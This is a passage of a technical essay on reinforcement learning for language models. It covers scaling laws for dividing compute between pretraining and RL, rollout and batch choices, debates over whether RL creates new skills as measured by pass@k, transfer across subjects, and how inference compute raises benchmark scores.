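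The study's joint law comes from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / 10²⁰ FLOP)

The first term is the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it depends mostly on the amount of pretraining data. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raises g by about 1.7 points. A better-pretrained model therefore scores higher with the same RL compute and improves faster as that compute grows.

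The best share of compute for RL rises with the total compute budget. It is about 20% at the point where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. With a small budget, the base model is too weak for RL to achieve much, so nearly all the compute should go to pretraining. Once the base model is good enough, more pretraining helps less and a larger share should go to RL. These shares maximize the score on a single attempt. When the model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, extra pretraining was often a better use of compute than extra RL.

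A 28% share means that RL uses about 39% as much compute as pretraining, whereas xAI showed equal amounts for Grok 4. This difference doesn't show that xAI spent too much on RL, because the chess runs were much smaller. They used 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP for RL, while Grok 4 probably used about 2.5 × 10²⁶, or 2.5 million times the top of that range.

The law is already less accurate at the edge of its own data. When the researchers left out all runs of one model size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes. It was 4.8 points for the largest models, which had 680 million parameters, even though the next size down was only about a third as large.

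The formula also has no ceiling on the gains from RL. The study derives its straight line by approximating the middle of ScaleRL's curve. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, with higher ceilings after better pretraining. Finding the ceilings of the larger models would take about ten times more RL compute per run. If those models level off too, the formula overstates the value of RL at large budgets.

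Chess is also unusual in ways that affect the best split between pretraining and RL. The models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every answer can be checked exactly, and pretraining loss falls much faster with extra data than it does for ordinary text. The study also counts FLOP instead of money, and a FLOP of RL usually costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. In a smaller test on mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same two links between pretraining and RL, but the test did not estimate the best split. The direction of the chess result may well carry over to larger models, but 28% is not a reliable target for them.

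### Problems, rollouts and steps

A developer that has settled on an RL budget still has to decide how to use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps

With about a million rollouts and 32 problems per step, a developer could take 4,096 steps with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 steps with 512. Taking more steps updates the model more often, but the smaller groups make each update less reliable.

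One study used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to train three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget, then stopped rising. With few rollouts per problem, the models improved quickly but levelled off early. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 rollouts per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and increasing the number to 2,048 brought no further gain.

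Smaller groups of rollouts per problem worked better on hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts. With very large groups, much of the compute went to problems that the model never solved and so learned little from. On the easier set, changing the number of problems per step moved the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per problem. On the hard set, the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1% respectively.

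Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups to reduced interference, which occurs when an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Some problems that the base model could often solve fell to pass rates near zero after training. With more rollouts per problem, improvement was more even. A developer that kept using 8 rollouts per problem might therefore see progress flatten and wrongly conclude that more RL would not help. ScaleRL's finding that group size hardly matters does not contradict this, since it covers only groups of 8 to 32 rollouts at a fixed batch size.

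The study also provides evidence that a shortage of tasks can waste compute. With 6,000 training problems, the score kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, it peaked at 256 rollouts. At 512, the model overfitted to the training problems and did worse on new ones. Better use of compute could not make up for having so few problems.

### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

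The choice of algorithm also depends on how many rollouts go into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a second model, called a critic, to predict scores. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, did more than 1,200 training runs, but only 96 used language models. The others trained small networks to balance a pendulum or make a simulated cheetah run.

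In the language-model runs, a 3-billion-parameter model learned mathematics with batches of 4 to 4,096 rollouts. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to do tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per rollout and batches of 128 to 2,048 rollouts. PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. In mathematics, the version of PPO that relied most on its critic fell behind GRPO at a batch size of 1,024, while the versions that relied less on the critic tied with GRPO. On terminal tasks, PPO led at 128 rollouts and the two methods tied at 2,048.

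The explanation is that a critic makes updates less noisy but can also push them in a slightly wrong direction. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction as

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + noise / batch size)

where c is the agreement that remains when the batch is so large that noise no longer matters. As an invented example, give PPO a c of 0.8 and a noise of 100, and GRPO a c of 1 and a noise of 1,000. With a batch of 100, PPO's agreement is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With a batch of 10,000, they are 0.80 and 0.95. The two are equal at a batch of 1,500. A bigger batch removes noise but does not correct the critic's errors.

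Longer tasks are noisier, so GRPO needs bigger batches to catch up with PPO. On the pendulum task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to beat the most critic-dependent version of PPO when each attempt lasted 5 actions, but 65,536 when each lasted 200. On the cheetah task, also with 200 actions per attempt, PPO with light use of its critic still led at a batch size of 65,536. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth the extra training it requires when compute is limited, and that with ample compute GRPO can match PPO without that extra training.

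This suggests that GRPO does not itself severely limit what RL can achieve, at least on tasks of moderate length. A critic may be more useful for agent tasks that last hours, because each rollout takes a lot of compute and huge batches may be impractical. That would fit Patel and AJ's expectation that the largest laboratories will keep using private versions of PPO. But the terminal experiments had one training run per setting and only 200 updates, so they are weak evidence about much longer runs.

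### A ceiling or a straight line

Developers tend to present RL progress as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI did for o1, Microsoft AI for MAI-Thinking-1, and Meta for Muse Spark. Such a line never levels off, while ScaleRL's curve approaches a ceiling. The middle of ScaleRL's curve is nearly straight, however, so a run that stops there fits both.

The earlier worked example shows how close the two can be. The line in this table passes through the curve at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours:

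| Chip-hours | Curve with a ceiling of 0.6 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 316 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3,162 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The curve and the line never differ by much more than 2 points over the first hundredfold increase, a gap that ordinary noise in the scores could hide. For the next tenfold increase, the curve predicts a gain of 3 points and the line predicts 16. A developer could find both equally convincing, but make opposite decisions about whether to pay for that increase depending on which one they used.

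*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a straight line and a curve that levels off describe the gains from more training. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 steps, both shapes fitted the scores almost perfectly. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model also trained on coding levelled off and fell increasingly below it.

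Neither formula is right for every run, even with the same base model and method. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a short stretch of training. The error bound grows with the square of the progress covered, so a close fit over a short stretch is only weak evidence for a forecast over a longer one.

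A power law is another possible shape for the returns curve. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits one to 63 models trained with RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss on test problems by the same proportion. Gains shrink, but the loss keeps falling towards zero, so performance has no ceiling below a perfect score. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) presents this formula alongside ScaleRL's.

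The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with an adjustable ceiling to their longest run. Using data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. Their own curve gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the run did level off near that value. The power law found the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, when a forecast is of little use.

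How researchers measure performance also affects the shape of the returns curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents, not language models, to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the best rating rose by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Average game scores were much harder to predict than Elo ratings.

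A straight line in Elo is an S-shaped curve in win rate. If the rating rises by d points per tenfold increase, the chance of beating a fixed opponent is

win rate = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^(d/400))

This is ScaleRL's formula with R0 = 0, A = 1 and B = d/400, or about 0.6 for these games. An agent can therefore improve steadily on a scale with no maximum while its win rate flattens near 100%. On OpenAI's chart for o3, another tenfold increase in compute at the same slope would take the AIME score past 100%, so the line has to flatten. That would show that the test had become too easy for the model, which might still be improving on harder problems.

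Even the Elo line overestimated performance at the largest budget. Its predictions were fairly accurate after one tenfold increase in compute, to 10¹⁸ FLOP, but about 80 points too high in both games after a second, to 10¹⁹. For agents of the size the researchers' formula recommended, the second increase added about 210 points in Starpilot and only 123 in Craftax. The recommended settings may no longer have been the best at that scale, and each game has only one result there.

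In Craftax, a larger agent beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵, a pattern that no simple formula would predict. The researchers suspect that the agents were giving up fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. If so, swapping one skill for the other needed no extra capacity, and the smaller agent gained more because it could practise more for the same compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues doubt that a single law holds for every RL environment. Language models start with far more knowledge, but developers also train them on many tasks at once, so learning one skill could similarly displace another.

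None of these studies tested a fitted curve for language models against a full tenfold increase in compute. The best evidence is that ten times more compute in an otherwise unchanged run improves results little once the run is near its ceiling. But developers rarely leave everything else unchanged. A bigger model, longer rollouts or larger groups can start a new curve with a higher ceiling, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best results at each budget came from a succession of such curves. A developer's models could therefore improve almost linearly for years even if every run levelled off.

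## Whether reinforcement learning creates skills that carry over

A model's score can rise after RL because the model has gained a new ability or because it uses an existing one more reliably, and the score alone does not show which. If RL can only make existing abilities more reliable, its benefit ends once they are reliable, and any new ability has to come from pretraining. The value of more RL also depends on whether the gains carry over to tasks that the training did not include.

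### The pass@k test

Researchers usually study the first question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If RL raises the pass rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points but pass@256 rises by only 0.6, so RL has added almost nothing as measured by pass@256. If the base model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@256 would be 2.5%, and RL that raised the pass rate to 1% would lift pass@256 to 92%.

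Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so a base model could in principle write any correct solution. Pass@k measures only whether correct solutions are common enough to turn up within k attempts.

RL is valuable even if it only makes an existing ability more reliable. A model with a 2% pass rate needs 50 attempts on average to get one success, while a model with a 60% pass rate needs fewer than two. If a program can check the answers, this improvement cuts the inference compute per success thirtyfold. The benefit may be greater when answers can't be checked automatically, because a user of the base model would have to find the one good answer among 50.

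### Base models that overtook their RL-trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared how open models performed on mathematics, coding and visual problems before and after RL. The mathematics models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The RL-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points when each model had 128 attempts per problem.

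Lucky guesses could inflate scores at large k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on coding tests, which a model can hardly pass by guessing.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL helped models find solutions the base model could already reach, but put some others out of reach. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised scores at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL, or tasks with many turns, would change the result.

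Nvidia researchers were more optimistic in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), arguing that RL could add a great deal in areas where the base model was weak. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning and trained it for an unusually long time. To keep the model's attempts varied, they penalised drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

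Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question:

| Task | Attempts | Before ProRL | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph so that no linked points match | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| The same | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Adding up the legs of a list of animals | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| The same | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 AIME | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

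Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Nvidia's view that RL adds most where the base model is weak. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead over the starting model even at the largest number of attempts tested.

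Both sides of this dispute tested small models from 2025, mostly on tasks that had short answers and required no tools. Their results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

### Gains hidden by losses

A later explanation, from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is that ordinary RL makes most of its updates on problems where pass@k cannot rise. With the usual eight rollouts per problem, a single success suggests a pass rate of about 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further updates on that problem still concentrate the model's attempts on the solutions it already produces most often. Only problems with no success in eight attempts have room to improve, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from them.

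Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

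The researchers then updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, making its wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems), whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7% (14 problems). The decline in pass@256 therefore results at least partly from how trainers choose problems. Avoiding the decline meant a lower pass@1 than GRPO's on the AIME and on two other tests.

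*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RL helps on problems where a model's most common answer is right and hurts on problems where the model produces the right answer, but rarely. The second kind of problem is where repeated attempts are useful. RL can therefore raise the score on one attempt while reducing what a developer gains from using more inference compute to run many.

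It is unclear whether longer training would reverse the loss. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes, and demonstrates in a toy example, that RL first reinforces common solutions and may reach rarer ones once the common ones have stopped changing. In the run by Chen and colleagues, however, most of the newly solvable problems appeared early and the losses built up later. Wu and colleagues found two tests on which coverage rose partway through training but ended below its starting point.

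What the model learned before RL may also matter. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on up to 50 billion tokens. When RL followed fine-tuning on worked solutions, it raised pass@1 on school mathematics but slightly lowered pass@32. RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both, perhaps because that model had not already seen solutions to the same questions. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested also went straight from pretraining to RL. On harder problems, direct RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched fine-tuning.

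### How RL changed the chess models' choices

Chess allows a closer look, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study behind the scaling law for dividing compute between pretraining and RL, did this for a model with 50 million parameters. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, every move's probability would change by the same rule:

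new probability ∝ (old probability)^α, with α above 1

The best fit after 750 steps of RL was α = 1.35, so the model became more decisive on average. But the rule accounted for only 17% of the measured change in move probabilities. Even with a separate α for each position, it accounted for a median of 49%.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but in other positions it reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% of the probability. RL eventually made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial share. These mixed effects help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

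A move with a probability just under 5%, say 4%, has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so a one-move puzzle would already count as solved under pass@128. If a puzzle needs two such moves, the chance of success is 0.16% per attempt and about 19% over 128 attempts, so training that only makes the same rare moves more likely looks much more like it has created a new ability.

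RL also led the models to consider more candidate moves in their reasoning and choose better among them, but they did not look further ahead. Few attempts contained a correct line four moves deep.

### Long tasks and combined skills

On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task in about 0.003% of attempts and has only a 0.7% chance of completing it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task in 37% of attempts. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how RL could make the whole task possible without improving pass@256 on any single step.

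Research on agents supports the same conclusion. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that an RL-trained agent's lead over its base model widened as both were given more attempts. Fine-tuning on the same training data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. They attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration.

In mathematics, Wu and colleagues found the reverse when they trained two copies of one model on the same data, one with RL and the other with fine-tuning. The RL copy scored higher on Minerva with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% to 66.9%). Conclusions about RL from mathematics problems may therefore not hold for agents, which now account for much of developers' training.

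Whether RL can teach a model to combine skills seems to depend on whether earlier training included examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. When fine-tuning had included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part alone. Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had, so the need for examples may vary with the task.

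### Transfer to other subjects

RL on many other subjects improves a model's mathematics, but RL on mathematics improves other subjects less reliably. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four kinds of problems. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by about 20 points whichever kind the model trained on. Science scores improved somewhat after training on other subjects. Scores on logic and puzzles barely improved unless the model trained on them directly.

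Some of the 20-point gain may come from formatting rather than better reasoning, because RL also teaches a base model to present its answer in the form the grader expects. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test. They attribute part of the gain from short RL runs to better instruction following.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model with RL to find mathematical counterexamples raised its score on MATH-500 from 13% to 65%. Better answer formatting could account for much of that gain. On GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly, RL still raised the score from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%. This is good evidence of a modest gain in reasoning, though it only shows transfer from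 one kind of mathematics to another.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) suggests why transfer might be limited. It finds that RL improved models' behaviour by changing the probabilities of their outputs, while leaving their internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The finding covers only one kind of error, but if it holds for other skills, RL should transfer best to subjects the model already knows well from pretraining.

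Developers pay for copies of programs such as Slack and for thousands of tasks set inside them, which suggests that they do not rely on transfer alone. They would have little reason to buy these if training on mathematics and code carried over fully to office work. The way they organise training also suggests this. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialist teachers for reasoning, code, mathematics and agent tasks, merged their skills into one model, then repeated the process with updated teachers.

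Neither practice proves that transfer is weak. Specialist models let teams work separately and prevent training on one skill from damaging another. A wide range of environments might improve transfer if it teaches general habits, such as checking a result before moving on. But developers evidently expect direct training on a type of work to add something that training on mathematics and code does not.

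### Researchers' own views

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three people who train models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at the AI company Baseten.

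Millidge described a future in which AI excels at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still falls short at real work. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. Schulman described a recurring pattern in which a new model amazes its users, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so as they run into its poor judgment or its failure to check its own work.

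*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion, covers Schulman's and Millidge's explanations of why RL works. Schulman said that skills had carried over from easily checked tasks to ones that are harder to check, although there was no prior reason to expect this. Millidge attributed much of RL's success to mid-training, an earlier stage in which the model learns from large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimated that this stage brings the model about 80% of the way to its final state.

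Millidge also saw an advantage in the pass-fail grade, which Ord had treated as a weakness because it carries little information. Imitation trains a model to reproduce every token of an example, including irrelevant ones, while the grade depends only on whether the answer is right. O'Neill added that RL changes the parameters very little, so the model keeps its general abilities but gains little new knowledge.

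In O'Neill's account, a model's pass rate on one task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, and the average of many such jumps looks like steady progress. At a pass rate of 0.5%, pass@256 is already 72%, so most of even this jump would count as existing ability under the test. Schulman also noticed that RL-trained models reuse the same themes and character names in fiction, a loss of variety that resembles the narrowing pass@k measures in mathematics.

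Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI's reasoning team to Cursor, puts more weight on RL's limits. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, he discussed how poorly RL generalises and how little practical effect a gold-medal result in competitive programming had. Cursor designs its models and its product together, which fits that view because it brings training closer to the work users do.

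### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

The proofs of 2026 show that RL-trained models can do much more than repeat their training data. OpenAI's models could not have copied a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because the conjecture had been open since 1991. Anthropic's model likewise could not have copied the 3-SAT algorithm it discovered.

These results do not settle whether RL created the ability. Yue and colleagues argued that RL-trained models find solutions their base models could also have produced, and a new result does not refute this, because a base model can also produce text that nobody has written before. If the base model would find a particular proof only once in a billion attempts, checking would be too expensive. Outsiders cannot run the test at all, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models or said how many attempts their systems made.

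Pretraining, inference compute and RL also improved together. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems when their pretraining loss reached about 0.76, which suggests that better base models mattered. More inference compute could have made up for a low pass rate, since proof-checking software can pick out a single success. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 attempts would find a proof 99.3% of the time. RL made long reasoning productive enough for such searches to be worth running. Each of the three makes the others more useful, so there may be no meaningful way to divide the credit among them.

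The proofs are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that progress in checkable fields is a reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Parts of that job, such as making a program faster or lowering a model's loss, resemble the mathematics. O'Neill distinguishes this kind of research from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. A proof of a famous conjecture starts from a goal that mathematicians have already stated.

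## How far spending on a single request can be raised

RL made long reasoning productive, so a developer whose RL gains slow down can still have a trained model do more work on each request. Ord expected most further gains to come this way. This approach works only if the model can use far more compute well than it used per task in training. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, and to wait and pay for it.

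### Compute extrapolation

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, asks what happens when a model uses more compute per task than it did in training. For example, if models' longest chains of thought in training had 100,000 tokens, some would gain nothing from using a million, while others would keep improving. Tillman calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

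Tillman sets the training level at the N for which tasks using at most N FLOP each account for 99% of all training compute, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort it. If a run had several million tasks of 10¹⁷ FLOP and one of 10²¹, N would stay at 10¹⁷, because the model would have learned little from the one long task.

He proposes two measures of how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the model's gain beyond N with the gain that its earlier trend, f, would have predicted for compute C:

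score = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model's score has risen 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, reaching 50 at N = 100,000 tokens. The trend predicts 60 at a million tokens. If the model scores 55, it has gained half of what the trend predicted, so the slope is 0.5. If its score then stops rising at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20 times N, and the score there is about 56.5. A model with a slope of zero would stay at 50 however much the user paid.

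Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 could not usefully reason for longer than they had in training, and that developers began to master this extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Tests of early open models fit this view. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 and another open model, s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. Both did best at about 12,000 tokens and worse with more. Software can easily force a model to keep reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that blocks the marker ending s1's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which raised s1's scores within a limited range.

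Agents had a similar limit. According to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, the best models of April 2025 stopped improving after a few hours on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models from every release period eventually level off, but the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

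Developers have also lengthened their training rollouts, so growth in the useful budget does not prove extrapolation. Microsoft AI, for example, raised its rollout limit sixteenfold within a single run. Most developers do not publish the lengths they train on, so outsiders cannot calculate N. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) presents an RL method meant to train on short rollouts and extrapolate from them, which would avoid much of the expense and delay of very long ones.

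### Which curves still rise

The broadest public test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had a much larger token budget than evaluators normally allow and could keep submitting new answers to the same task. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right.

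| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
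| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the budget rose by 37%. All six models were still improving on it at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is much less certain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than most of the newer ones.

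AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that success rates on cybersecurity tasks also rose with the token budget. In the later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tried on a set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in this set needed at least 10 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models went from completing tasks that take humans about 2 hours to completing 14-hour tasks, in both cases with an 80% success rate.

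Part of this increase comes from longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is longer. A person also costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. In AISI's results, a twentyfold increase in tokens extended the task length sevenfold. Returns diminished, as the budget per hour of human work nearly tripled, from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million.

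These long runs are the best public hint of compute extrapolation. Training on a task with 64 rollouts of 50 million tokens each would use 3.2 billion tokens every time the task came up, so it seems unlikely that any model was trained on many such tasks. AISI cites even longer runs on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

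All six models levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that longer reasoning also did not improve answers, or made them worse, on RealWorldQA and often on HallusionBench, two sets of questions about images. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in code, mathematics and hacking. Tillman likewise expects higher ceilings where a model can recognise small steps forward.

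SWE-Bench Pro is an exception, since its curve is nearly flat even though an agent can run code. When the software told the models whether each answer was right, 99% of their failed runs on this test ended because they kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, 39% of failed runs used up their token budget. A larger budget can help in those cases, but it does little for a model that keeps repeating an answer.

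A curve can also flatten because the test has become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for improvement, though open problems like those OpenAI's models have solved are still hard.

### Recognising the right attempt

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, although in ordinary use somebody has to choose which answer to keep. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

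*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much that choice matters. A model with about a billion parameters made 32 attempts per problem at school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Checker that is wrong 10% of the time | 53.1% |
| Checker that is wrong 30% of the time | 28.7% |
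| Checker that is wrong 50% of the time | 21.1% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |

Every row except the first used the same attempts. A checker with a 10% error rate lost nearly half the benefit of a perfect one, and a checker with a 30% error rate was much worse than a vote.

Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the wrong answer wins more often, and accuracy on that problem falls from 30% toward zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to explain why the share of problems with at least one right attempt can keep rising while the accuracy of voting stalls.

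Votes also split when a problem has several valid answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested up to 32 attempts at 126 problems about cause and effect. For two trained versions of a model, voting stopped improving after 16 attempts, while a rule-based checker kept finding more right answers.

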